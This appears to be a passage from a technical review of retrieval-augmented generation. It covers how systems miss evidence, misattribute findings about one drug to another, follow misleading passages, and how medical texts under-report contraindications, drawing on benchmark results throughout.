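The facts needed for a MultiHop-RAG question can in principle all be found in one search, unlike those in a chain. *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) describes an agentic system for such questions. At each step, the language model chooses whether to search by keyword, search by embedding, open a passage or answer.

One of the questions that A-RAG failed on, with GPT-4o mini as its language model, was "Who married the publisher of abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" Answering it requires knowing that Frederick Douglass published the paper and that Helen Pitts Douglass was his wife.

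1. It searched by keyword for "The North Star, publisher, married". A top result mentioned William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper but did not publish it.
2. It opened Nell's biography and found no answer there.
3. It searched for "William Cooper Nell, married, wife".
4. It opened another passage about a marriage, which was irrelevant.
5. It answered with Nell's name and that of a Sarah Jane Emery.

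A-RAG missed the passage that names Douglass's wife because neither of its queries contained his name. The passage was in the collection, and the same retriever returned it when another system searched for Douglass. A-RAG's first mistake led it both to miss the evidence about Douglass and to base its answer on evidence about Nell.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, use this example to separate two causes of missing evidence. A passage is "unreachable" if no query the system could have written would make the retriever return it. It is "unasked" if such a query exists but the system never ran it. The two cases look the same afterwards because the passage is absent in both. Nobody can try every possible query, so nobody can prove directly that a passage is unreachable. But if a change in the queries alone makes the retriever return the passage, it must have been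 reachable.

This distinction also affects how to interpret the title of Banerjee and colleagues' paper. They ran one query per question, so their low coverage reflects both passages that the retriever could not find and passages that a different query would have found.

### A register of open sub-questions

Wei and colleagues added a register to A-RAG to change its queries without changing the retriever. The register lists the sub-questions that still need an answer.

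1. The system runs one embedding search with the original question and takes the top five passages.
2. The language model reads the question and these passages and writes the list of sub-questions. It marks one as "active" and the rest as "pending".
3. The system builds a query from the original question, the active sub-question and a note on what is still missing.
4. The model reads the new passages and updates the list. It marks a sub-question "resolved" if it judges the evidence sufficient and records the supporting passages. If new evidence contradicts the sub-question's premise, it marks it "retired".
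5. Ordinary program code enforces two rules. An open sub-question cannot disappear unless the model retires it, and the model cannot delete a supporting passage from the record.
6. The system repeats steps 3 to 5 until no sub-question is open, then answers. If it runs out of searches first, it gives a partial answer and lists what it could not support.

On the North Star question, the opening search identified Douglass as the publisher. The list therefore started with sub-questions about his marriage, and one more search found his wife. The opening search contributed at least as much to that success as the list did. Across MuSiQue, however, accuracy reached 48.7% when the list was written without the opening passages, compared with 50.2% for the full method and 44.9% for plain A-RAG.

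The first passages retrieved can also mislead the model. For a question about when a guitarist's birthplace became a state capital, the model's first list of sub-questions wrongly treated the city as Houston. A later passage named Austin as the capital of Texas, so the model dropped the sub-question, searched for the guitarist's birthplace and found the right date, 1839. Plain A-RAG gave the wrong date, 1836.

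Wei and colleagues compared the two systems on 1,000 MuSiQue questions in October 2026, again with GPT-4o mini. They used two embedding models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. They sorted the wrong answers by cause, using the passages that MuSiQue marks as necessary.

| Cause of wrong answer | MiniLM, A-RAG | MiniLM, with register | Qwen3, A-RAG | Qwen3, with register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
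| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error or premature answer | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Abstention | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Disagreement between graders | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| Total | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

Missing-evidence failures fell by 148 with MiniLM and 109 with Qwen3, but the total number of failures hardly changed with either model. Wei and colleagues conclude that once the search finds more of the evidence, the main problem becomes judging whether that evidence is sufficient.

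The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the two systems' errors were sorted slightly differently. When the register system marked a sub-question resolved while evidence was still missing, Wei and colleagues counted the error as a premature answer, which they class as a reasoning error. Plain A-RAG doesn't record which sub-questions are resolved, so they counted the same mistake as missing evidence. If the register left the number of ordinary reasoning errors with MiniLM at 52, the other 86 reasoning errors would be premature answers that also lacked evidence, and the fall would be from 382 to 320. With Qwen3, the same calculation gives a fall from 383 to 350. The true falls could be larger, since a system that finds more evidence also has more chances to misread it.

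Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this sorting may undercount A-RAG's premature answers. They also report only totals and don't identify which questions changed. The language model's output varies from run to run, so a second run of plain A-RAG might also have recovered some passages, and running it twice would have shown how many.

The accuracy scores are better evidence that the register helps, though not in every test. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with MiniLM, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3%, while the amount of retrieved text stayed about the same. On MuSiQue with Qwen3, accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 42.8%.

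Long chains remained hard for the register system. With MiniLM, it correctly answered 57% of MuSiQue's two-step questions but only 29% of its four-step questions. On comparison questions, it was correct 87% of the time in HotpotQA and 88% in 2WikiMultiHopQA. A comparison question already names both entities, and a system that finds only one of them can still guess.

### When the system finds the passage and confuses the entity

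In February 2026, Du and colleagues had reported a similar shift from missing documents to faulty reasoning. They read the first 100 wrong answers from plain RAG with GPT-4o mini and the first 100 from A-RAG with GPT-5-mini. On MuSiQue, 51 of plain RAG's errors came from a failed search, retrieving too few passages (a small k) or a gap in the collection. For A-RAG, they classified 82 of the 100 as errors in the chain of reasoning. The largest group of these, about 33, was "entity confusion", in which the model had opened a passage with the right answer but other information led it to a wrong one.

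However, their reasoning category is very broad. It includes about 23 cases of badly written search queries and 8 in which the system ran out of steps before finding the answer. Adding these to the 9 cases in which the system gave up or the collection lacked the answer gives about 40 failures to find evidence, compared with 51 for plain RAG. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same regrouping gives about 49 failures to find evidence and 32 cases of entity confusion, so finding documents was still the larger problem there.

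The comparison changes the language model as well as the search method. Wei and colleagues' counts suggest that this matters, since missing evidence accounted for 69% of A-RAG's wrong answers on MuSiQue when it ran on GPT-4o mini with MiniLM. The two teams classified errors differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but agentic search alone evidently doesn't guarantee the shift.

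Shares of errors can understate how much both problems shrank, because total errors also fell. Plain RAG with GPT-4o mini got 61% of MuSiQue questions wrong, and A-RAG with GPT-5-mini got 26% wrong. If the 100 errors from each system are typical, failures to find evidence fell from about 31% of all questions to about 10%, and entity confusion affected about 9% of questions in the newer system. Some of the entity confusion cases would be false grounding, but the category covers any distraction, so their number is unknown.

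### Lists whose answers lie far apart

The answers to a list question can be in passages that barely resemble one another. Answering "Who are the directors of movies produced by Eric Newman?" requires passages about a zombie film, a superhero film and a science-fiction film. The question comes from QAMPARI, one of two test sets used in *Beyond Single Embeddings* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, November 2025). The other, AmbigQA, has ambiguous questions with several valid answers, such as the date of a film's premiere and the date of its general release.

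One study tested four retrievers on about 25 million Wikipedia passages and counted a search as successful only if the top 100 passages included all the answers. For each question, it measured the average distance between the embeddings of the needed passages. All four retrievers did worse as this distance grew, even among questions with the same number of answers. A larger model, NV-Embed-v2, was better at retrieving distant passages on AmbigQA, but on QAMPARI most of its advantage came from questions whose passages were close together.

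The two-target geometry predicts this result, but the test doesn't prove that distance causes it, because questions with scattered answers may also involve rarer entities.

To fix this, Chen and colleagues built an encoder called AMER, which produces several query vectors for one question. It generates them one at a time, using each vector as input for the next, until it reaches a preset number. The system runs a separate search with each vector and takes results from the rankings in turn. During training, an algorithm matches each vector to a different needed passage, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error. The encoder can therefore learn to produce vectors for all the passages without having to follow a particular order.

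On artificial data with five widely separated targets per query, AMER found all five every time, while an encoder that produced one vector per query found all five at most 21% of the time. The data strongly favoured AMER because some targets pointed in opposite directions. AMER's gains on real questions were much smaller. The table gives the percentage of QAMPARI questions with every answer in the top 100, for encoders built on four language models. The last two columns cover the third of the questions whose needed passages were least alike.

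| Encoder built on | One vector, all questions | Five vectors, all questions | One vector, least alike | Five vectors, least alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 6.5 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3B | 8.5 | 10.6 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.4 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 8B | 11.7 | 11.9 | 8.5 | 8.9 |

Chen and colleagues describe these as average relative gains of 21% on all questions and 145% on the least similar third. That third has about 177 questions, so a rise of four percentage points means about seven more complete lists of answers. Even the best encoder left at least one answer out of the top 100 results for 88% of questions. On AmbigQA, where questions have 2.6 answers on average, the score of the encoder built on Llama 8B rose from 62.6% to 66.3%.

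The experiment tested the idea only in a limited way. Chen and colleagues kept the passage embeddings fixed and trained with random negatives, and better training might help either kind of encoder. They also chose the number of query vectors separately for each test set, whereas a working system would receive some questions with two answers and some with forty, without labels to tell them apart.

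### Lists in company documents

For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built an artificial company archive of about 512,000 emails, chat threads, tickets and other documents. Twenty of the benchmark's 500 questions test completeness. Each needs 2 to 10 documents for a full answer, 6.5 on average. In May 2026, they tested keyword search (BM25) and embedding search with k = 10, and an agent that explored the files with command-line tools. GPT-5.4 wrote and graded the answers.

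| Search method | Recall, completeness questions (%) | Correct answers, completeness questions (%) | Recall, project questions (%) | Correct answers, project questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46.5 | 40.0 | 65.5 | 60.0 |
| Embedding search | 33.4 | 40.0 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| Agent | 59.0 | 35.0 | 43.2 | 37.5 |

The agent found the most documents for the completeness questions but answered 7 of the 20 correctly, while each of the other methods answered 8. Sun and colleagues suggest that its high recall may come from exploring nearby files after it finds one relevant document. But on the 40 project questions, which need 2 to 9 documents each, the agent had the lowest recall. With only 20 completeness questions, its lead in recall on them could be partly luck.

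The table also can't show how often a system found every relevant document, because Sun and colleagues report recall but not full coverage. The grading of correctness was lenient about detail, so some answers may have been marked correct even though documents were missing. Sun and colleagues pooled results from all three methods to look for relevant documents they had failed to mark, but a document that all three methods missed would have stayed unmarked.

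### Facts about pairs

Finding more of the scattered evidence would help little with a question about whether two drugs interact, because the system has to pick out one passage from many that nearly match. The 21 missed drug pairs that Bang and colleagues reported show that systems can often fail on such questions.

EnterpriseRAG-Bench has a related category, "constrained" questions, whose conditions rule out all but one or two of many similar documents. For example, a question might be about a database that an outside provider manages, when other documents describe one that the company runs itself. Embedding search had a recall of 83% on the 30 constrained questions, compared with 49% on basic questions that need one document. Combining several conditions therefore does not always hurt embedding search, perhaps because each condition adds wording to match. Two drug names may add much less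 to match, especially if they were rare in the encoder's training data.

Sun and colleagues' way of writing these questions could be adapted for testing pairs. They use a language model to look for a group of similar documents, identify how they differ and write a question that only one of them answers. The model also records the look-alikes and lists statements that a correct answer must not contain, which catches answers based on the wrong document. In a test of drug pairs, the look-alikes would be entries that share one drug with the pair in the question. Researchers could then count how often the search missed the right entry and, separately, how often the model answered from a look-alike.

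## Experiments on how models answer from wrong or missing evidence

Researchers can test whether a model answers from a look-alike passage by putting passages they have chosen or altered into the prompt, instead of relying on a search, and comparing the answers. Because they know what the prompt contained, they can tell a reading error from a retrieval error.

### Evidence borrowed from another drug

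In July 2026, Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models for what they call deceptive grounding. Their benchmark has a factorial design, which tests several conditions in combination to separate the effect of each. Under the hardest conditions, the models presented evidence about another drug as evidence about the drug in the question, at rates of 8% to 87% depending on the model.

Those conditions were meant to provoke the error, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Models did differ greatly in how they handled bad passages. Medical and biomedical models, which developers had trained further on text from those fields, made the error at rates of up to 86.7%. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialization makes the error worse. The maximum alone would be weak evidence for that, because the fair comparison is between each medical model and the general model it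 started from.

To find out why models misattribute or invent evidence, Caruzzo and colleagues removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models then never attributed evidence to the wrong drug, and in every remaining failure they invented evidence. Caruzzo and colleagues infer that a lack of evidence on drug X triggers both errors. On this reading, the model tends to produce some anyway, using findings on drug Y if the passages contain them and making some up if they don't.

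A filter that removes passages about similar but wrong items might therefore lead the model to make up answers instead of basing them on those passages. That would still be some progress, because faithfulness checks can catch made-up answers.

Borrowing and inventing overlap, because a model can also borrow from memory. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tested models on fictitious drugs and looked up each claim in a sample of 70 answers that treated such a drug as real. In 22 answers, every claim was traceable to a real drug. Another 33 mixed real facts with made-up ones, and only 15 contained nothing traceable. Often the model had mistaken the fictitious name for an alias or brand name of a real drug. This suggests that "invented" evidence about drug X may be a true finding about drug Y that the model remembers from training. The sample doesn't measure how often models treat a fictitious drug as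 real, because it includes only answers that did.

Caruzzo and colleagues also measured the error in a deployed system. Across 740 drug-disease pairs, 7.8% of the answers (about 58) had deceptive grounding. For recently approved drugs, the rate was 13.6%. A new drug probably has fewer documents, which leaves more places in the top-k for documents about older, related drugs. The models and encoders have also seen its name less often. These rates come from one system and may not hold elsewhere, but the overall rate is a better guide to ordinary use than the benchmark's 87%.

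### Why the usual checks pass such an answer

Suppose a doctor asks whether drug X prevents relapses of a disease, and the best passage retrieved is a trial report on drug Y. The model replies that drug X is an effective option, that a trial in 412 patients found 31% fewer relapses, and that the most common side effect was headache. It cites the report and accurately copies the figures for drug Y.

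| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The cited report exists and contains the figures | Pass |
| Invention | Every figure comes from a retrieved text | Pass |
| Faithfulness | The report supports "a trial in 412 patients found 31% fewer relapses" | Pass |
| Contradiction | Nothing in the report conflicts with the reply | Pass |
| Entity | The report is about drug X | Fail |

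A strict faithfulness check might catch the statement that drug X is effective, because it names the drug. The other three statements (the size of the trial, the fall in relapses and the side effect) don't name it, so they would pass. None of the answer's evidence is about drug X, but the answer would then score 0.75, which suggests that it is mostly sound with one unsupported claim.

A check for contradictions is weaker still, because a report on drug Y would not contradict the reply even if the reply said "drug X led to 31% fewer relapses". *Faithful by Design* (July 2026) found a related problem in language models' summaries of clinical trials. Unsupported claims were the most common failure and the one that an automated entailment score was worst at detecting. The researchers attribute this to the difference between a claim that the source doesn't contradict and one that it supports.

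As a remedy, Caruzzo and colleagues propose checking directly whether the cited evidence applies to the entity in the question. They tested the check against human labels, which they reweighted to correct for how they had sampled the answers. Of the answers it flagged, 97.0% really did cite evidence about the wrong entity (precision), and it flagged 98.7% of all the answers with this error (recall). They report that no existing evaluation framework included a check of this kind.

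At the deployed system's rate of 7.8%, 78 of 1,000 answers would have deceptive grounding. If the check had the same precision and recall here, it would catch 77 of them and wrongly flag about two sound answers. But precision depends on how common the error is. If the 97% precision was measured on a set where half the answers had the error, the check wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound answers. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 28 of the 922 sound answers here, and its precision would fall to about 73%.

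An entity check also has to allow for evidence about one item that validly applies to another. If every drug in a class has the same risk, an answer about drug X can use a study of drug Y, as long as the answer tells the reader that this is an inference. The same question of whether evidence applies comes up when a passage names only a disease family.

### True evidence for a neighbouring question

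False grounding can also happen when the evidence is true but answers a slightly different question, not only when two drugs are similar. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave such evidence to agents that search repeatedly before they answer. In one example, the question is which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture. The agent finds a page that correctly names the film the presenters first announced, and gives that film as the answer.

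To build such cases, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite a benchmark question to keep its topic but change its answer. They checked that the new answer was right for the rewritten question and wrong for the original. They then asked the agent the original question, after adding to its search results documents that contained the rewritten question and its answer. They did this for 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, running each question three times. The table shows their August 2026 results as percentages, averaged over the four benchmarks.

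| Model | Accuracy, ordinary results | Accuracy, neighbouring evidence added | Gave the neighbouring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 47.8 | 38.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.6 | 38.1 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 56.3 | 9.3 |

The loss of accuracy mixes the effects of the two retrieval errors. The agents saw the same number of results in both conditions, so the added documents could push useful ones out. The last column measures false grounding more cleanly, but it still counts any cases where an agent would have given the neighbouring answer anyway.

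Accuracy also does not reflect all of the false grounding. On the XBench benchmark, Tongyi DeepResearch gave the neighbouring answer in 27% of runs. Nearly half of these runs were on questions that it had also got wrong with ordinary results, so they could not lower its accuracy. The agent was about twice as likely to give the neighbouring answer on those questions as on the ones it had answered correctly (41% against 21%). Evidence for the wrong question seems to mislead the model most when it has no good answer of its own.

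Gemini may have resisted the added documents because it rarely opened them, not because it read them carefully. In a sample of 100 XBench runs, the documents appeared in the search results every time for both Gemini and Tongyi, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. Gemini might do worse in a system that pastes the top-k passages straight into the prompt, where the model can't choose which results to open.

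A model can also detect the mismatch and still answer incorrectly. Asked for a chemical's identification number in the PubChem database, Tongyi correctly identified the neighbouring answer, 325.8, as a molecular weight. It then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the identification number of the wrong chemical. An entity or constraint check on the final citation might have missed this error, which was in the choice of what to search for.

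Neighbouring evidence sometimes helped. With it, Gemini's accuracy on the BrowseComp+ benchmark rose from 43.0% to 52.3%. In one case, Gemini used the neighbouring answer as a clue to find the right one. Removing everything that isn't strictly about the question would also remove such clues.

Zhang and colleagues also instructed GPT-5 mini to keep the original question's constraints fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported. On XBench, the share of neighbouring answers fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the added evidence rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so most of the avoided errors probably turned into other errors.

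### When models follow a wrong passage and when they discard it

Several experiments test whether a model that can answer a question correctly without retrieval still does so when given a wrong passage. Most of them use false or slanted text, so they test false grounding only indirectly.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter the passages for 2,250 questions in four ways. One of these, the entity swap, replaces an entity in the passage with a different one. The table gives the same model's accuracy on about 560 entity-swap questions, from experiments run between January and March 2026.

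| Passages and instructions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No passages | 43.7 |
| Swapped entity, ordinary prompt | 58.4 |
| Swapped entity, prompt to override the passages if they conflict with established facts | 79.3 |
| Swapped entity, five-step prompt | 88.0 |

In the five-step prompt, the model writes down the answer that the passages imply, then the answer from its own knowledge. It compares the two, identifies the statement that causes any conflict, and gives a final answer. The large gains over the ordinary prompt suggest that the model could often detect the swap but did not act on it unless asked to check.

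However, the model scored 88% with swapped passages and only 44% with none, so the swapped passages must still have contained useful evidence. Chen, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that many alterations probably left the right answer recoverable. Their test therefore partly measures whether a model can spot one foreign detail in otherwise sound text. A complete notice on drug Y contains no such detail, because all its sentences agree with each other and the only mismatch is between the notice and the question.

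The five-step prompt raised accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1% across all four kinds of alteration, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.2% on unaltered passages. At those rates, it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of questions come with altered passages. Oddly, the model did better on altered passages than on unaltered ones with this prompt. This may be partly because the scoring could give credit for hedged or partial answers.

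Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) scored 76% to 79% on the altered passages with the ordinary prompt, and the five-step prompt raised their scores by two to five points. The Claude models may be more robust than Gemini, or the alterations Gemini made may mislead Gemini more than they mislead other models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse when the only passage stated a popular misconception as fact. On 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions, the model answered 15% correctly with the ordinary prompt and 62% with the five-step prompt. The experiment did not include a run without the passage, so the share of errors caused by the passage is unknown. The ordinary prompt also encouraged the model to rely on the passage.

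Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, dealt with that problem by first asking 100 TruthfulQA questions without passages. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Only the correctly answered questions counted in the next stage, where each model received three passages. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama generated the false ones. The table shows how many of these questions each model then got wrong, reconstructed from the reported rates. Llama's rates fit a total of 48 questions better than 49.

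| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o, of 74 | Llama 3.1 8B, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Three true | 28 | 20 |
| Two true, one false | 31 | 23 |
| One true, two false | 34 | 28 |
| Three false | 42 | 27 |

GPT-4o lost 14 more answers with three false passages than with three true ones, and 8 of those 14 were lost when the last true passage was replaced with a false one. One question asked for the surname of a Republican politician and businessman called Donald, described as a neoconservative with a long and varied career. The model still gave the right answer, Rumsfeld, when two of the three passages were false, but answered "Trump" when all three were. But when asked for the number of neurons in the human brain, it changed its answer from 86 billion to 97 billion with only two false passages.

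The losses with three true passages are surprisingly high. Some of them are unrelated to the passages. Yigit-Sert kept only questions that a model had answered correctly once, and at the non-zero temperature used, the model would probably have answered a few of them wrongly on a second attempt without passages. The remaining losses are mostly due to missing evidence.

Fact-checking is a harder setting because the passages are neither clearly true nor clearly false. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) introduced RAGuard, a dataset of 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact and 16,331 Reddit posts as the collection to search. The models had to label each claim true or false, and the prompts warned that the passages might be unrelated or incorrect. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of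 the eight models.

| Model | No passages | Top passage | Top five passages | Misleading passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than without them. Zeng and colleagues chose the posts for the last column in a way that almost guarantees low scores. They gave GPT-4 one post at a time and labelled a post misleading if GPT-4 then judged the claim wrongly. Similar models are likely to fail on the same posts. Claims with such posts may also be harder than average, in which case comparing the last column with the first overstates the effect of the posts. The two middle columns are a fairer measure of the effect of an ordinary search, at least on Reddit.

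One of the misleading posts is close to false grounding. It seems to contradict the claim but is about a different year. The model treated the contradiction as real and changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. Four people who judged a sample of 64 claims coped better with the posts. The two experts' accuracy stayed about the same and the two non-experts' accuracy improved, though four people are too few to say much about human readers.

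In all these tests, the model's own knowledge is its main defence against a bad passage. The model knows much less about drugs approved after its training ended, and people have more reason to use retrieval for questions about those drugs. The higher rate of deceptive grounding for recently approved drugs fits this pattern.

### False reassurances and false warnings

When evidence is about the wrong item, models may accept a reassurance more readily than a warning, or the reverse. Liu and Gao tested both in *Trusting the Tool* in October 2026, but their subject was computer code.

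In Liu and Gao's experiment, a model reads a function written in C or C++ and decides whether it contains a security flaw. The prompt also includes notes from an analysis program about which operations the code checks. For functions with a flaw, Liu and Gao replaced true notes with false assurances that the missing check was there. For functions that programmers had repaired, Liu and Gao replaced true notes with false alarms that the check was missing. They then compared the model's verdicts with the ones it gave when the notes about the same operations were true. The table gives the results for deepseek-chat.

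| Notes | Functions | Accuracy, true notes | Accuracy, false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assurance about a flawed function | 83 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| False alarm about a repaired function | 67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

False assurances led the model to clear dangerous code, while false alarms made it more accurate. The answers suggest that this is because the model usually responded to an alarm by going to the line in question, finding the check and rejecting the note. It more often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on. By a conservative automated count, it disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances.

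When Liu and Gao asked the model, in a separate call, to check each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the claims in the false assurances and 79% of those in the false alarms. The gap was wider for whole functions. Among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 and every false alarm in 48. Proving that a check is absent is probably somewhat harder than finding one that is present, but most of the difference seems to depend on whether the model checks the notes against the code.

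Across eleven model configurations, no false alarm lowered accuracy by more than chance could explain. In a replication on seven new models, false assurances lowered flaw detection by 13 to 19 points in four, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The size of the effect is less certain, because deepseek-chat lost only 6 points on a fresh set of functions, which could be chance, and 8 points when all its results are pooled. Models that called nearly everything vulnerable changed little in either direction.

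Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify worked well on the first set of functions but failed on a second. A separate checking step, which listed the refuted notes in the final prompt, raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 0.54 to 0.66 on 300 new pairs of functions. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could be due to chance.

If drug questions worked the same way, a model given evidence about the wrong drug would be more likely to call a dangerous drug safe than to call a safe drug dangerous. Bang and colleagues' audit partly fits this, since GPT-4o mini gave false warnings in only 5 of 152 answers about safe drugs and drug pairs. But the audit's collection contained only warnings, so it can't show whether the model would have accepted false reassurances more readily than false warnings.

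There are two good reasons to doubt that the result carries over in full. First, the code was in the prompt, so a model that looked for the missing check could find it, but a patient's question about drug X contains nothing that could refute a warning about drug Y. Second, the notes made false statements about the right function, whereas false grounding involves true statements about the wrong drug, so a model that checked every sentence of the warning against the facts would find nothing wrong.

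The effect on effort is the most likely to carry over. An agentic system could stop searching after it retrieves a reassuring passage about drug Y, before it reaches the notice on drug X. A warning might prompt it to search again. These experiments did not test either possibility.

### Answering without the needed evidence

When the needed passage is missing, a model can abstain, answer from memory or make something up. To separate these cases, Joren and colleagues first labelled whether each question had sufficient context. Large models of 2024, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the context was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models, such as Gemma 2, often answered wrongly or abstained even with sufficient context.

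Insufficient context can still help a model, which can fill the gap from what it learned in training. Joren and colleagues found cases where a model answered correctly when given passages that didn't fully answer the question, but failed without them. A system that abstains whenever a detector judges its context insufficient would lose those correct answers.

Missing evidence can also make a model withhold an answer that it knows. This probably explains many of the 28 correct answers that GPT-4o lost in Yigit-Sert's test with three true passages. A keyword search chose the passages, so they could be true without containing the answer. The prompt told the model to use them, so it may well have hedged when they didn't answer the question. Yigit-Sert counted a reply as wrong if it didn't state the correct fact.

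The confidence scores support this explanation. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer as 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral and 2 for assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.607 higher on average with three false passages than with three true ones. The scale stops at 2, so the 28 wrong answers with true passages averaged at most 0.393. Their total was therefore at most 11 points, which means at least 17 scored 0. Most of the supposed overrides with true passages were hedged answers in which GPT-4o had not adopted a false claim.

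By the same arithmetic, the average for three false passages is at least 1.6, so GPT-4o sounded most certain when its evidence was worst. In this test, a reader who saw only the answer would notice missing evidence more easily than false evidence, because a hedge signals that something is missing. The result comes from one model and a few dozen answers, and one person rated the wording.

Newer models can still answer from memory when the evidence changes, and an ordinary support score may not detect this. *The Hallucination Dependence Index* tests for it on 119 lung cancer cases, with models that include GPT-5.4 mini and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model gets the same prompt twice, with only the evidence changed. The index is the fraction by which a model's unsupported claims decrease when it is given the evidence. A model that makes 10 unsupported claims without evidence and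 4 with it would score 0.6.

A model can score low either because it abstains without evidence, and so has few inventions to remove, or because it writes much the same answer whatever the evidence. The researchers therefore measure how much the two answers overlap, since overlap tends to be low when a model abstains and high when it answers from memory. The distinction matters for a drug question because an answer from memory may happen to agree with the retrieved notice. It would then look well supported but would stay the same if the notice changed.

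## Audits of source texts and of systems in practice

Audits check samples of texts and systems as they are. They can measure how often ordinary texts lack a needed fact and how often a working search misses one, which experiments with planted or altered passages can't do. They can also find errors that nobody thought to plant, such as an answer about a rash that used information about a comic-book character. But auditors usually change nothing, so they often have to guess why an error happened, while experiments can isolate the cause.

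### Safety facts missing from the source texts

Evidence can be missing from the source texts before any search begins. In *LABEL* (November 2026), Rayeed, Stewart and Ma compared how often medical texts mention a drug's indications (the diseases it treats) and its contraindications (the conditions that make it dangerous). They drew three of each for 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a database of links between drugs and diseases. They then searched each drug's Wikipedia article and about 40 research abstracts from PubMed for the name of each disease or condition, or a common alternative. For 472 of the drugs, they also searched the official labels on file with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

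Well-known drugs have longer articles, so the main comparison is within each drug:

odds ratio = (indications mentioned / indications not mentioned) ÷ (contraindications mentioned / contraindications not mentioned)

If the texts mention two of a drug's three indications and one of its three contraindications, the odds ratio is (2/1) ÷ (1/2), or 4. Rayeed and colleagues took a weighted average of the drugs' ratios, where 1 would mean no difference.

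| Text | Drugs | Indications mentioned (%) | Contraindications mentioned (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 574 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 574 | 26.3 | 11.4 | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 574 | 29.0 | 15.9 | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label | 472 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 1.05 |
| Label's own section for each kind of fact | 472 | 19.1 | 2.6 | 9.85 |

A better search of the same text would probably not close the gap. Devoting half of the PubMed search budget to adverse effects and contraindications raised the share of contraindications mentioned by only 1.2 percentage points over a general search. Full papers may contain more than their abstracts.

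Whole FDA labels show almost no gap, but only 2.61% of the contraindications appear in the section headed "Contraindications". PrimeKG seems to use the word "contraindication" more broadly than the labels do, so the low figure doesn't mean that manufacturers leave formal prohibitions out of that section. Four annotators read sentences that mention a contraindication and classed more than 80% as warnings or precautions and only about 10% as formal prohibitions. Labels put warnings in other sections, so a system that indexed only the Contraindications section would still miss most of the contraindications.

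The percentages are less reliable than the comparison. Even whole labels mention fewer than a quarter of the contraindications, partly because PrimeKG may list a subtype, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, where the text has only "myasthenia gravis". Rayeed and colleagues did not measure how many of the missing facts result from this mismatch.

Some matches come from the wrong drug. A search for the label of tretinoin, an acne medicine, can return the label of a product that combines it with the antibiotic clindamycin. That label warns of colitis because of the clindamycin. Rayeed and colleagues kept such labels because a retriever would return them too. A system that answered from this one could wrongly warn a tretinoin user about colitis.

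Language models don't seem to fill the gap from memory. In a test with five options and no passages, where guessing would score 20%, Qwen2.5-14B picked the right disease for 50% of indications but only 27% of contraindications.

Rayeed and colleagues tested whether three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Granite-3.1-8B) can use a safety fact when they have it. The models answered 450 questions about indications and 406 about contraindications, either choosing among five related diseases or saying that there was not enough information. They answered first from memory and then with an excerpt from Wikipedia and PubMed. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

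| The excerpt mentions | Contraindications | Indications |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | +14.2 | +11.1 |
| Only the disease's family | +0.3 | −8.2 |
| Neither | −8.9 | −11.3 |

The models improved at least as much when the excerpt stated a danger as when it stated a benefit, so they had no special trouble reading warnings. When the excerpt mentioned neither the disease nor its family, they abstained far more often (by 33 points on contraindications). Abstaining is the right response to a lack of evidence, but the models also abstained on some questions they had answered correctly from memory.

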